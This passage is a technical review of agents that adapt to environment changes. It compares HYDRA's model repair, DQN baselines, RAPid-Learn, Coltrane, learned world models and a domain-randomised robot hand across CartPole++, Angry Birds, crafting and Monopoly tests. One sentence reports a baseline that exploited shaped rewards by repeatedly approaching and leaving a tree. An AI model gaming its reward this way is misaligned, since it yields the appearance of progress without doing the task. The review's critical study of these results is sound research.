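When the cart became heavier, both DQN agents fell to about 20 per cent of full reward and both planners to about 40 per cent. If the reward counts the steps the pole stays up, the DQN agents kept it up for about 0.8 seconds of a four-second episode and the planners for about 1.6. Mohan and colleagues attribute the difference to the planner's model, which describes the system in general terms and can stay accurate enough in some situations even when one number is wrong, and to the DQN's policy, which they consider much narrower.

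Their other CartPole++ tests make that explanation harder to accept in general. Mohan and colleagues report DQN results only for the heavier cart.

| Change | Effect at first | HYDRA afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cart mass from 1 to 10 | Planners fall to about 40% of full reward, DQN agents to about 20% | Full reward in as few as 6 episodes |
| Push force doubled | Planner loses 80–90% of its reward | Full reward within a couple of episodes |
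| Push force quadrupled | Planner loses 80–90% of its reward | Full reward within a few episodes, sometimes after a wrong repair |
| Pole three or four times longer | Clear drop | Recovers much of the loss |
| Gravity from 9.81 to 20 | No significant drop | Attempts no repair |
| Gravity from 9.81 to 40 | Slightly worse than at 20 | Attempts one repair in 30% of trials |
| Gravity from 9.81 to 80 | Loses control | Keeps attempting repairs without success |

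When the push force was doubled, the planner's performance fell at least as much as the DQN agents' had with the heavy cart, even though the change was smaller. Doubling the force raised the acceleration from each push from about 9.1 to about 18, while the heavy cart cut it to about 1.0. A push that is too strong presumably does more harm than one that is too weak because it throws the pole over to the other side.

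An explicit model can therefore fail as sharply as a learned policy, depending on which parameter is wrong. HYDRA's designers, Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, write in a short summary of the project, *Self-monitoring Adaptive AI Agents Operating in Open Worlds*, that both model-based and model-free agents may fail catastrophically after a novelty. The only evidence that planners are more robust at the moment of change is one comparison on the heavy cart and a similar one in the earlier two-dimensional study.

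The gravity tests are weaker evidence of robustness than Mohan and colleagues suggest, because changing gravity does little to make this task harder, as Boult and colleagues found with their much simpler agent. A DQN might have coped just as well. HYDRA also made no repairs at a gravity of 20, which means it failed to detect a real novelty. This did not hurt its performance here, but it would matter to an engineer who relied on the agent to report changes.

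Mohan and colleagues say the cart and pole became uncontrollable at a gravity of 80. (These values come from their main text; a caption gives 20 and −40.) A rough calculation leaves some doubt about this. A push can right a motionless pole only if the cart's acceleration exceeds gravity times the tangent of the pole's angle. That limits the lean to about 5.8 degrees on the heavy cart, which HYDRA mastered. The limit is about 6.5 degrees with the light cart and a gravity of 80, although the pole falls nearly three times as fast.

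A controller with the right model and fast enough reactions might therefore have coped. HYDRA's search is biased toward short repairs, but it changes the gravity value in steps of 1, so the correct repair would have taken about 70 steps. Without a reference controller that uses the true gravity, it is hard to tell whether the task was impossible or the search failed.

### Six episodes against three hundred

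HYDRA regained full reward on the heavy cart in as few as six episodes, while the adaptive DQN reached only about 40 per cent after 300. This is the clearest difference between the two, though the DQN's figures are inconsistent. Mohan and colleagues write that it gained about 10 per cent to reach 40, but also that it had fallen to about 20, so either it started its recovery nearer 30 or it gained about twenty points. The trials lasted 30 episodes, so the 300-episode result must come from longer runs that they do not describe.

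HYDRA still recovered faster than the DQN. After 300 episodes the DQN had reached 40 per cent, which only matched a planner that had not adapted at all. However, these results do not show that HYDRA recovers exactly fifty times faster. Six episodes is HYDRA's best case rather than its average, and the DQN had not recovered when the reported run ended, so its recovery time is unknown.

Episodes also differ in length. At 20 to 40 per cent of full reward, 300 episodes contain about 12,000 to 24,000 steps, or four to eight minutes of simulated time. HYDRA's six episodes contain at most 1,200 steps, or 24 seconds. HYDRA also needs computing time, but planning an ordinary episode takes less than a second, and even six of the slower, 19-second repairs would add less than two minutes. On a physical cart, where someone has to set the pole upright after each fall, the number of episodes would matter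 more than the computing time.

HYDRA sometimes needs several episodes because its first repair may be wrong or incomplete. On the heavy cart, it occasionally updated the model more than once, each time bringing its mass estimate closer to the true value.

An earlier version of the agent recovered more slowly from smaller changes. Piotrowski and colleagues tested it on the ordinary two-dimensional cart in five trials, again with static and adaptive versions of a planner and a DQN. In each of two tests, they slightly changed the pole's length and one other parameter. The adaptive planner took about 20 episodes to regain its best performance. The planners' performance again dropped less at first than the DQN agents' did, though Piotrowski and colleagues show this only in graphs.

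A tenfold change in one parameter took as few as six episodes to repair, while slight changes to two parameters took about 20. This fits how the search works, because one wrong value is easier to find than two. But the two studies used different carts, inconsistency formulas and repair procedures, so the number of parameters may not explain the difference. A controlled test would use the same version of HYDRA throughout and change one, two and three parameters at a time.

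### Reading a repair

HYDRA's printed repair for the heavy cart adds 9.0 to the mass and zero to everything else shown. The agent's model now uses a cart mass of 10 instead of 1 and keeps the old values for gravity, the pole and the push. An engineer can read this repair and check it by weighing the cart. The repair makes sense if the cart has picked up a load, but if the mass is still 1, the engineer knows to look at the motor.

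The adaptive DQN offers nothing comparable. An engineer could test how its new policy behaves, but couldn't tell from its weights what it had learned about the cart.

The inconsistency score printed with the repair is some reason for caution. The correct repair scored 0.0068, only about a quarter below the threshold of 0.009, while Mohan and colleagues report a score of 0 in the unchanged environment. They don't explain why some error remains once the mass is right, but HYDRA's equations may match the simulator slightly less well when the cart is heavy. A wrong repair could also score below the threshold, and the printout doesn't show which other repairs came close.

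When Mohan and colleagues doubled the push force from 10 to 20, HYDRA consistently estimated it at 20 or 21. This is their best evidence that repairs can be accurate as well as useful. When they quadrupled the force, HYDRA first made a wrong repair in some trials, and the results varied widely between episodes 11 and 17 before it settled on a correct one. One likely reason is that the pole fell so soon, since an agent that loses 80 to 90 per cent of its reward has only 20 to 40 steps in each episode from which to work out what happened.

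The agent corrected these errors because its wrong model made wrong predictions in the next episodes, which triggered another repair. This doesn't happen when a wrong model correctly predicts everything the agent encounters. That could occur if a repair reduces the push force in the model when the cart has actually become heavier.

Neither of the two repairs from the two-dimensional study matched the actual changes. The later project summary by Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues reprints both to illustrate how experts could assess and validate the agent's adaptations. An expert could read these repairs, but would be misled about the cart by taking them at face value.

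So an interpretable repair is best treated as a hypothesis that someone can check, which is still an advantage over a set of weights. How much this helps in practice is untested, because none of these studies gave repairs to engineers and measured whether they spotted the false ones. Mohan and colleagues also don't report how many of the ten heavy-cart trials ended with the right mass, which would have measured characterisation directly.

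### Angry Birds and Minecraft

CartPole++ suits HYDRA because a few equations describe it almost exactly. ScienceBirds, a version of Angry Birds, is a harder test because HYDRA's model of it is only approximate and the agent fails some levels even before anything changes. Mohan and colleagues ran five trials of 30 episodes each and increased gravity after the seventh episode, so that the birds fell short of their targets. They don't state the size of the increase.

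The inconsistency score rose immediately and success dropped. HYDRA then adjusted its value for gravity and had regained its earlier performance by episode 28, the twenty-first after the change. Its waiting period in this game accounts for part of the delay. How soon it found a useful repair varied greatly between trials. With five trials, one lucky or unlucky level moves the success rate by 20 percentage points, and the trials ended two episodes after the reported recovery. The result makes it plausible that repair works with a rough model, but it is weak evidence of how reliably it works. Mohan and colleagues did not test a DQN in this game.

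A second ScienceBirds experiment tested task re-prioritisation on the level with the collapsing platform. After the change in episode 5, a version of HYDRA without this strategy failed completely. The version with it learned to shoot the upper pig first, and its success rate rose in later episodes but stayed well below its success rate before the change. The shot at the upper pig succeeds only about half the time, and with two birds for two pigs, one miss loses the game. The two versions differed only in this strategy, so the improvement was due to re-prioritisation.

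The change in PogoStick helps the agent. Breaking a tree yields four, six or ten logs instead of the usual two. The experimenters called the smallest increase the hard version because it is the most difficult to notice. The agent earns 128,000 points for making a pogo-stick but loses points for every action, including roughly 4,000 for cutting down a tree.

HYDRA updated the number of logs in its model after the first episode in all three versions. Its average score rose from about 10,000 to about 15,000, roughly the saving from cutting down one fewer tree. Most of Sutton's agents missed the new shortcut in their maze, but HYDRA noticed the improvement because it was already cutting down trees, and its prediction failed each time. A better resource that it never used would not have caused a failed prediction.

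It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the repair. Even an agent with the old model could see from its inventory that it had enough logs and make a new plan that skipped the remaining trees. HYDRA replans when it has too few logs, and a static planner that also replanned when it had too many might capture part of the benefit. Mohan and colleagues included a static planner in their CartPole++ tests but report none for PogoStick.

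### Which changes the monitors noticed

Repair depends on the agent first noticing a change. Mohan and colleagues measured how well HYDRA's reward monitor separated shots in altered ScienceBirds levels from shots in ordinary ones. The table gives the AUC for each change, where 0.5 is chance, and labels each change with a type from HYDRA's list.

| Change | Type | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity stops affecting birds | Constraints | 0.909 |
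| A butterfly adds life points to nearby pigs | Interaction | 0.865 |
| A magician turns objects into pigs | Interaction | 0.855 |
| A radioactive area kills any bird | Constraints | 0.764 |
| The blue bird splits into five | Activity | 0.546 |
| New styrofoam block | Class | 0.536 |
| New orange bird | Class | 0.536 |
| New object that teleports birds | Class | 0.530 |
| A storm pushes the birds | Processes | 0.528 |

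The monitor performs close to chance on five of the nine changes. It can detect only changes that alter the score of a shot. A new block that breaks much like the old ones provides little evidence of a change.

The separate monitor for unknown objects covers some of these gaps. Mohan and colleagues tested it on six types of level with new objects or characters, using ten samples of each, and report perfect detection. The monitor missed the orange bird, so either the bird was not among the six types or detection was not perfect. Only the plan inconsistency monitor could detect a storm, because a storm is not an object.

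Mohan and colleagues evaluated the plan inconsistency monitor only through the repairs it triggered, and they do not report how often it missed changes or raised false alarms. A false alarm would lead HYDRA to change a correct model, so a user would want to know how often that happens over hundreds of ordinary episodes.

Mohan and colleagues report that HYDRA detected and adapted to two of the eight types of novelty, attribute and constraints, and detected two more, class and interaction, in at least one environment. The count depends on some uncertain labels. For example, they list the extra logs in PogoStick as a change of attribute in one place and of interaction in another. If the logs count as a change of interaction, HYDRA adapted to three types.

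### What a fair comparison would need

The comparison between the two planning agents on the heavy cart is the best controlled. They shared a model, a planner and a starting level of performance, and only the one with monitoring and repair recovered, which is good evidence that repair caused the recovery. HYDRA and the DQN differ in nearly everything. Only HYDRA has the equations of motion, looks ahead, checks for changes and searches for a cause, so the experiment can't show which difference produced its advantage.

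HYDRA also had the correct answer among its options. A designer had written the equations and chosen the step sizes, which put the new mass exactly nine steps away, the doubled push and tripled pole length ten, and the largest increase in logs eight. An agent in an open world may face a change that its designer did not list, however reasonable it is for an engineer to supply good physics.

A simple test would be to remove the cart's mass from the list and repeat the experiment. HYDRA might compensate by reducing the force of the push, which would let it balance the pole again but give a false diagnosis, or it might find no repair at all. Another test would be to use the CartPole++ novelty in which blocks attract the pole, a change that none of the 14 numbers can represent.

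The choice of novelties also favoured HYDRA. Independent research groups had created them, but HYDRA's designers selected the ones they expected their method to detect and accommodate. Their adaptation results therefore show what repair can do in suitable cases but do not give a success rate for novelties in general. Goel and colleagues tested their own architecture more strictly, using Minecraft-like worlds with novelties that the development team had not seen. They report that their agents could still complete tasks efficiently.

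Mohan and colleagues tested only one model-free algorithm, a standard DQN. They do not give the size of its replay buffer, its learning rate or how often it explored after the change, and any of these could account for much of its slow recovery. With a buffer of a million transitions, nearly all the stored transitions would still have come from the light cart after 300 short episodes.

A better-equipped DQN would receive the same alarm as HYDRA when predictions start failing, then discard its old transitions and explore more. Comparing it with the original DQN would show how much of the delay came from not knowing the world had changed. The better-equipped DQN would probably still need many more episodes than HYDRA, because it would have to learn the effects of each push from scratch or from unhelpful starting values.

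Another baseline would be a model-free agent trained on carts with many different masses, pole lengths and forces. HYDRA's designer knew that these numbers might change, and it is reasonable to give the learner the same knowledge through varied training, the only form in which it can use it. The heavy cart would then be less novel to the agent, but HYDRA's list of parameters prepares it in a similar way. With a memory, the agent could also infer the mass from the first few pushes without updating its weights.

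A third option is a learner that starts with some knowledge of physics. El Asri, Sigaud and Thome (2024), in *Physics-Informed Model and Hybrid Planning for Efficient Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning*, use partial physical knowledge to learn a model of a system's dynamics, then train a model-free policy and action values on imagined trajectories from that model. They designed the method to learn from less data, not to handle novelty. Testing it on the heavy cart would help show how much an agent gains from knowing physics and how much from diagnosing a fault.

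The most demanding comparison for HYDRA may be a simple agent that keeps its equations and planner but replaces the monitors and step-by-step search with a least-squares fit of the 14 numbers to the recorded motion after every episode. If this agent also recovered in six episodes, HYDRA's recovery would be due mainly to the equations, and diagnosis would add little on this task. If the agent adjusted the numbers in response to noise, or changed several numbers to account for one fault, that would show that HYDRA's threshold and its preference for short repairs are useful.

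All these agents would need to face the same changes, including doubled push force, on which the static planner did worst. The trials should run long enough for the slower learners to recover, so experimenters can report the median number of episodes each agent takes to regain, say, 90 per cent of its earlier reward.

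## Experiments with planner-learner hybrids and learned world models

An agent can't handle every change by adjusting the numbers already in its model. For example, adjusting the number of logs per tree would not help HYDRA if it suddenly needed an axe to fell a tree. The agent would then have to add a skill, a fact about an unfamiliar object, or a new rule. Researchers have built agents that add each of these, and the new experience they need ranges from almost none to hundreds of attempts.

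### Learning only the step that broke

*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) keeps a planner for the parts of a task that still work and uses reinforcement learning only for the action that fails. The paper tests this method on a version of the pogo-stick task in a 12-by-12 grid. The agent starts with a planning model that lists the conditions and effects of each action. To extract rubber, for example, the agent has to hold a tree tap and face a tree, and the expected effect is one more piece of rubber.

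In the hardest novelty in the RAPid-Learn experiments, ordinary trees no longer yield rubber. A rubber tree appears in the arena, and the agent gains a new action, placing the tap. The agent has to stand one block away from the rubber tree, place the tap next to the tree, and then extract the rubber. The planning model has no term for standing one block away from a tree, so correcting its numbers could not make it describe the solution.

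1. The planner makes a plan from the old model, and the agent carries it out until an action doesn't have its expected effect. Here, extracting rubber produces none.
2. The agent checks whether it has already learned a skill for that action. If not, it sets up a learning problem that starts where the plan broke.
3. It uses the plan to work out which states would count as success: those with the missing effect (rubber in the inventory) or the effects of a later step that depends on it. Reaching one earns a reward of 1,000 if the planner can find a way from there to the goal. It costs 350 if the planner can't, for instance because the agent has wasted its wood on extra sticks. Every other step costs 1.
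4. A small neural network learns a policy for this problem by trial and error. Each episode restarts the world, and the agent follows the old plan back to the point of failure.
5. When the policy succeeds reliably, the agent stores it as a skill for the failed action and resumes the plan.

The planner also guides exploration, on the assumption that whatever is new caused the failure. In up to 30 per cent of episodes, it first takes the agent to a randomly chosen new object. During exploration, the agent favours the new actions and the one that failed. One version favours these actions equally, and another gives a larger bonus to the ones the agent has tried less often.

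Whenever the plan calls for rubber, the agent tries the old action first and switches to the learned skill if that fails. Goel, Shukla and colleagues leave turning the skill into a planning rule for future work.

### Five changes in a crafting game

The table gives the average number of steps to adapt over ten trials. The guided column shows the faster of the two guided versions in each case.

| Change | RAPid-Learn, unguided | RAPid-Learn, guided | Actor-critic transfer | Policy reuse |
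|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber requires a tap placed by a rubber tree | 37,300 | 28,500 | Never converged | Never converged |
| Trees require an axe and the crafting table is on fire; the agent already holds axe and water | 6,930 | 4,020 | 176,000 | 808,000 |
| Trees require an axe, which lies in the arena | 1,490 | 1,300 | 98,000 | 557,000 |
| The crafting table is on fire; water is in the arena | 5,120 | 4,400 | 167,000 | 790,000 |
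| Trees yield planks by scraping but no logs | 1,720 | 2,010 | 68,600 | 193,000 |

Both baselines learned the whole original task with a neural network and continued training after the change. Actor-critic transfer used PPO and kept the old policy and value estimates, while policy reuse kept only the policy. Policy reuse had the same learning algorithm and settings as RAPid-Learn, so it is the better comparison for judging what the planner contributes. Where policy reuse converged, it needed roughly 100 to 400 times as many steps as the guided RAPid-Learn agent. Actor-critic transfer needed 34 to 75 times as many.

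Goel, Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that the full planning model biases the comparison heavily in their agent's favour. To help the baselines, they added rewards for intermediate products during the original training. The first version of these rewards taught a baseline agent to keep turning away from a tree and approaching it again until time ran out. With better-designed rewards, PPO learned the original task in 247,000 steps. After the changes, it still needed between 68,600 and 176,000 steps when starting from its old weights.

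Most of RAPid-Learn's advantage seems to come from the smaller learning problem, because unguided exploration was nearly as fast in three of the five cases and slightly faster in one of them. The bonus for rarely tried actions, c√(ln t / N), may also have been too small to matter much. Here t is the number of steps so far and N is how often the agent has tried the action. With the published value of c, 0.0005, an action tried once in 300 steps gains only about 0.001 in probability. Guidance mattered more in a separate test without the ready-made actions for walking to an object, where unguided exploration failed to find a reliable policy for the burning table when the water was in the arena.

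Faster adaptation did not always produce a better policy. The two guided versions succeeded in 86 and 87 per cent of later episodes with scraped planks, compared with 93 and 94 per cent for the baselines and 96 per cent for the unguided version.

These step counts also don't show how many attempts the agent needs. Its convergence test covers about the last 100 episodes, so even the quickest result, 1,300 steps, took roughly a hundred attempts. The first success must have come sooner, and some of those attempts only confirmed that the policy was reliable. Restarting a crafting game a hundred times is easy, but it would be much harder to return a robot to the point of failure each time with its materials restored. Goel, Shukla and colleagues name the greater burden of interaction as an obstacle to real-world use.

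RAPid-Learn also gives its agent more information about the novelty than its name for the problem, "executor discovery", suggests. The agent gets a list of new objects and actions, and its sensor input reserves a place for every object that could appear. The method responds only when an action fails, so it ignores changes that would make the task easier.

### When inference is enough

Some unfamiliar objects require no new skill. *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, 2021) describes a crafting agent that uses no reinforcement learning. The agent keeps facts and general rules in a knowledge base and compares them with what it senses after every action.

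In one test, a fence appears around the crafting table just as the agent collects its last ingredient. The agent has never seen a fence, but its rules imply that anything occupying a place in the arena is a material, and it assumes that materials are breakable unless it has a fact to the contrary. It adds the fence to its knowledge base, makes a new plan that breaks through it, and finishes the pogo-stick. The task took an average of 90.4 steps over 50 trials, compared with 87.7 without the fence. An agent trained by reward alone would need practice to learn the same response.

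If the fence were unbreakable, the agent would discover a second novelty when it tried and failed to break the fence. The agent could not infer that an axe breaks materials nothing else can, because no rule in its knowledge base implies this. Muhammad and colleagues propose that in such cases the agent experiment with new objects, for example by trying to break a tree while holding a new axe.

An independent team tested the agent on 180 scenarios with new kinds of object or changed attributes. The agent raised no false alarms and detected 84.5 per cent of the novelties. It found at least 90 per cent of the new objects but only about two thirds of the changed attributes. Some of the changes it missed were to the material of the arena's walls, about which it had no expectations. On average it completed between 76 and 91 per cent of tasks after the change, depending on the kind of novelty and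 its difficulty. The same results include an overall figure of 56 per cent, which can't be an average of these groups, so the agent's true success rate is unclear.

Inference is quick where general rules apply, and learning can find behaviour that the rules don't describe. The later neurosymbolic architecture of Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues combines the two. Holder and colleagues describe it as a mixture of symbolic planning, counterfactual reasoning, reinforcement learning and computer vision, in which a violation of the planner's expectations triggers detection and adaptation.

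### Letting the learner call the planner

RAPid-Learn must work out from its original plan where a new skill should end. In *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), the learner discovers this itself. When the planner gets stuck, reinforcement learning takes over with one additional action, CallPlanner, which returns control to the planner. The planner then makes a new plan from the agent's current state and follows it until it reaches the goal, runs out of time or gets stuck again. The learner treats this whole sequence as one step.

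The simplest example is a robot that has to move along a row of cells and switch on a light at the end. The corridor has a door that is missing from the planning model. The robot gets a reward of 1 when the light comes on and nothing before that, and the discount is 0.8 per action. If opening the door takes two actions and the rest of the task takes ten, a robot that learns to do everything itself gets a discounted reward of 0.8¹¹, or about 0.09. A robot that calls the planner once the door is open gets 0.8², or 0.64. The discount therefore encourages the learner to solve only the new part and hand over as soon as the planner can continue.

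The robot can use the same policy at each door. Li and colleagues tested this in corridors with two to four doors and in buildings with up to 25 rooms, after training in buildings with four rooms. A version without CallPlanner got past the first obstacle and then stopped making progress. The full method's performance levelled off after about 15,000 steps in these two environments, recorded as 150 sequences of 100 steps. The full method also outperformed a pure reinforcement learner in both environments and in a third, where the robot has to rotate a coffee jug before it can pick it up.

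The learner can handle several doors partly because its policy receives only the state of the nearest object it can interact with, so the length of the corridor makes no difference. If a switch across the room controlled the door, the policy would not receive the information the robot needs. Li and colleagues expect their selection rule to fail in more complex and realistic environments. They also train a single policy for all novelties, which they say would not work if an environment contained several different kinds of novelty.

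CallPlanner makes the method more flexible than RAPid-Learn, because the new plan need not resemble the old one. But this flexibility also means the agent gets a reward only at the final goal, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it might need far more experience in a complex environment. They did not compare the two methods directly. Both need an initial planning model good enough for the remaining work, and both learn a policy that people can't read.

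### Small changes to a program

The agent in *Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) produces a new model instead of a new skill. It has a program that describes how the world changes, and it looks for small edits to the program that would explain what it has observed. An edit can add a new case, so the agent can represent some changes that a fixed list of numbers cannot.

Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues explain in *An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds* how an earlier, 2022 version of Coltrane does this in Monopoly. The agent represents a die in layers. Individual rolls come from a probability distribution, and the distribution comes from a type of die, such as one numbered 1 to 6. A single roll of 8 rules out a die numbered 1 to 6, but the agent needs many rolls to tell a loaded die from a fair one.

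Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of the explanations on a list, but the right explanation may not be on it. So Coltrane also tests statistically whether any current explanation makes the observations plausible. If none does, it declares a novelty and writes new candidate programs, starting with small changes to the old program.

If a Monopoly player lands on Boardwalk and finds that its price has doubled, the change may affect only Boardwalk, every property of its colour, or every property on the board. The rents may also have doubled. Coltrane creates a candidate explanation for each combination and drops those that later observations contradict. For changes to the layout of the board, it may keep thousands of candidates at once. HYDRA, by comparison, keeps only the best repair it finds.

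Coltrane plans with its candidates before it has settled on one. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a move by simulating many continuations. The search repeatedly picks a promising position, adds a move, plays the game forward with a simple rule and uses the result to update the value of the earlier moves.

The agent stops each simulation after 100 game actions, about 10 to 20 turns, because random play to the end of a Monopoly game would take too long and give a weak signal. It then estimates each player's expected income from the rents and the chances of landing on each square, and recalculates these estimates when the program changes. If railway rents rise tenfold, railways become more attractive in the search without anyone rewriting the strategy.

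### Winning at an altered Monopoly

The most informative test of Coltrane compares the same agent with novelty detection switched on and off. For each of 11 changes that Coltrane could represent, Loyall and colleagues ran 100 games with detection on and 100 with it off. The table shows the results for seven of these changes and the average for all 11.

| Change | Games until Coltrane identified it | Wins per 100 with detection off | Wins per 100 with detection on |
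|---|---|---|---|
| Boardwalk takes up ten spaces | 4 | 39 | 61 |
| Red properties cost a quarter as much and earn ten times the rent | 2 | 43 | 64 |
| Rents rise on Indiana Avenue | 2 | 34 | 45 |
| Players roll one die | 100 | 52 | 59 |
| The dice have different odds | 25 | 52 | 50 |
| Boardwalk and Park Place swap positions | 2 | 45 | 40 |
| Repair cards cost more | Never | 45 | 38 |
| All 11 changes | | 44.0 | 49.5 |

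The improvement over all 11 changes is statistically significant, but it comes mainly from the first two rows. In the other nine changes together, Coltrane won 420 of 900 games with detection on and 402 with it off. The row for repair cards shows how much chance affects these scores. Coltrane never identified that change, so the agent was effectively the same in both conditions, but it won seven more games in one of them.

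As with the slippery bridge, correctly identifying a change helps an agent only if the change affects which action is best. A player should buy red properties when they become cheap and lucrative, but swapping two neighbouring squares hardly affects strategy. Coltrane identified that swap within two games and gained nothing from it.

In a separate test, an independent team introduced changes unknown to the designers, in roughly 120 trials of 20 games. Coltrane won 50.0 per cent of games before the changes and 51.8 per cent afterwards, against three opponents programmed for the altered rules. The standard error was 3.6 percentage points, so there was no measurable gain or loss. Without results for an agent that doesn't adapt, it's impossible to tell whether Coltrane recovered or the changes did little harm. Coltrane noticed most changes within a single game or not at all.

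The 2022 version did worse in the crafting game, where it completed the pogo-stick in 34 per cent of the independent team's altered games. In the designers' own tests, it scored zero when the walls changed material, even though the change was irrelevant to the task. It detected the change every time, but its planner seems to have run out of time because so many blocks were altered. Muhammad and colleagues' agent had no expectations about the walls, so it didn't detect when the independent team changed them. An agent that monitors more of its environment also needs a way to judge which changes it can ignore.

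According to Holder and colleagues, the 2025 version also handles changes in VizDoom, a simulator based on the shooting game Doom, and can find new heuristics for its tree search. Loyall and colleagues report that it brought performance back to its earlier level, and sometimes higher, in both their own demonstrations and an external evaluation.

### World models learned from data

All the agents above begin with a model that people wrote, but an agent can also learn one from experience. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a world model. It predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Agents in the Dreamer family learn a neural network world model and train their policy on episodes that the model generates. This reduces the amount of real experience they need, as long as the model is accurate.

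An agent with a learned world model can compare its predictions of what will happen with what does happen, which a DQN cannot do. A sudden rise in prediction error can therefore signal that the environment has changed. But the agent still has to correct the model, and until it does, its imagined episodes train the policy for the old environment, so generating more of them reinforces the old behaviour.

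A replay buffer full of old transitions can slow the world model's adjustment to a change, as it can slow a DQN's. Once the model predicts the change, the policy still has to learn a new response from imagined episodes. This may help explain why PlaNet and DreamerV2 did poorly in the tests reported in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*.

An agent can avoid the first delay by learning its model in a form that one observation can correct, such as a rule or a line of code. Finding the right program among a vast number of possibilities has been difficult. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025) uses a large language model for this search. The language model proposes short probabilistic programs that describe how a world starts, how it changes, what the agent observes and what rewards it receives. The method compares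 each program's predictions with recorded data and uses the mismatch to prompt the language model for a better program. The experiments cover small textbook problems, simulated grid worlds and two search tasks for real mobile robots.

The method is designed to learn a new model, but the same loop could in principle repair an existing one after the environment changes. The language model would receive the old program and a few failed predictions and propose an edit. Unlike HYDRA's operators, its edits would not have to come from a list that a designer wrote for that environment. If blocks started to attract the pole, for example, it might suggest a force that weakens with distance, since physics texts describe many such forces.

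That breadth would not eliminate false diagnoses. A plausible program can fit a handful of observations for the wrong reason, just as a weaker push can seem to explain motion that a heavier cart caused. Keeping several candidates, as Coltrane does, would be at least as important when a language model writes them. It would also be hard to establish that a change was new to the language model, because its training text may well describe something similar.

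### Experience, prior knowledge and readability

The agents differ in what they need before and after a change. Their tests used different tasks, so the figures for the amount of experience show only its rough scale, not which method is better.

| Agent | New experience | What designers supply | What the agent adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muhammad and colleagues' agent | None beyond the first encounter, if its rules apply | Action rules and general facts about materials | Readable facts and action effects |
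| RAPid-Learn | 1,300 to 37,300 steps, in roughly 100 or more attempts | Action rules, a list of what is new, and restarts | A network for a named action |
| Li and colleagues' agent | About 15,000 steps in two environments | Action rules, low-level controls and a way to pick the relevant object | A network that ends by calling the planner |
| Coltrane | 2 to 4 games for most of its Monopoly changes, 25 to 100 for dice | A program of the game and the kinds of edit to try | An edited program, with alternatives |
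| Dreamer-type agent | Enough to correct both its world model and its policy | A reward and training in the original world | Changed weights throughout its networks |

In the crafting game, prior knowledge and experience can substitute for each other. RAPid-Learn took roughly a hundred attempts to learn that it had to fetch an axe before breaking a tree. Coltrane's designers had given it an edit that creates a special version of an existing action, such as breaking a tree while holding an axe. This lets Coltrane represent the axe's effect as a rule that its planner can use at once. In Coltrane's own tests, where an axe made chopping take less effort but wasn't required, it performed about as well in its last ten games as it had before the change.

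RAPid-Learn learned the behaviour without such an edit. Afterwards, it contained the name of the failed action and a network that gets around the failure, but no statement that trees now require an axe.

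## Experiments with agents that adapt from memory, without new weights

An agent with a memory can change its behaviour while its weights stay the same, as the agent trained on many rivers did at the broken bridge. Researchers have built robots and game players that adapt this way, some using model-free training. Those trained model-free are the strongest evidence against the claim that model-free agents must adapt slowly.

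### One set of weights for many environments

Suppose a designer wants an agent that can balance a pole on any cart. Let θ stand for whatever differs between carts, such as the mass, and let the simulator draw a new θ from a distribution p for every training episode. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average reward:

J(π) = E_θ∼p [ Σ_t γ^t r_t ]

The sum is the discounted reward from one episode, and E averages it over the carts. Researchers use the term "domain randomisation" for varying the simulator in this way.

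A policy whose only input is the present state has to follow the same rule on every cart. The best such rule is a compromise that works tolerably on all of them, which is robustness without adaptation. If the input also includes recent observations and actions, the same weights can produce different actions on different carts, because the carts respond differently. A push of force 10 lasting 0.02 seconds changes the light cart's velocity by about 0.18 units per second and the heavy cart's by about 0.02. An agent that remembers its last push and the cart's velocity before that push can tell the two carts apart after one step.

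A policy that uses this information earns more reward on average than the compromise, so ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce it without anyone programming the inference. This is called meta-learning. During training, the agent acquires a way of learning that it can use later with fixed weights.

A high success rate in varied conditions can come from either adaptation or robustness. Experimenters can tell them apart by erasing the agent's memory, or by checking whether it does better on later attempts than on its first. An agent that is merely robust should perform as well without its memory and should not improve over repeated attempts.

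### A robot hand whose physics change

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) describes a policy that OpenAI trained to turn a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered robot hand. Existing software worked out the moves, so the policy only had to flip the cube and rotate its faces without dropping it. The policy is a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. It learned by PPO entirely in simulation, from about 13,000 years of experience.

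Designers previously chose the ranges for domain randomisation by hand. Automatic domain randomisation starts with a single simulated environment, then repeatedly sets one parameter to the edge of its range and measures how well the policy performs. The range widens if the policy does well there and shrinks if it does badly. By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, and its mass from 36 to 158 grams.

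The wider ranges helped on the real hand. On the easier task of turning a plain block, a policy trained on hand-chosen ranges averaged 2.7 successful turns before it failed, while one trained for the same time on automatically set ranges averaged 13.3. The best Rubik's cube policy, which received face angles from sensors inside the cube, completed a sequence with 26 face rotations in two of ten trials.

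Akkaya and colleagues tested for adaptation by running 10,000 simulated trials of cube flips. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones settled at about 4. Part of that gain came from the cube's awkward starting position, so they also erased the policy's memory after the tenth and thirtieth flips, changing nothing else. The flip after each erasure took longer, and the policy then sped up again, so its memory must have held something useful about the environment.

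In two further tests, the environment changed without warning during a trial. When the experimenters drew new values for all the physical parameters, the hand flipped the cube more slowly at first, then recovered. The policy failed more often right after this change than after it lost its memory. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that it was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics. Outdated memories may be worse than none, although a sudden change in physics could also make the hand drop the cube whatever the policy remembers.

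When they disabled a random joint instead, the failure rate jumped and then gradually fell, but it stayed slightly above the rate in trials where the joint had been broken from the start. This may be because the memory had become hard to revise, or because the agents in those other trials had at least ten more flips to learn about the fault.

The redrawn parameters came from the training ranges. To test conditions outside those ranges, the experimenters put a rubber glove on the real robot hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy still completed several flips and rotations in each condition, but the experimenters didn't measure how much its performance dropped.

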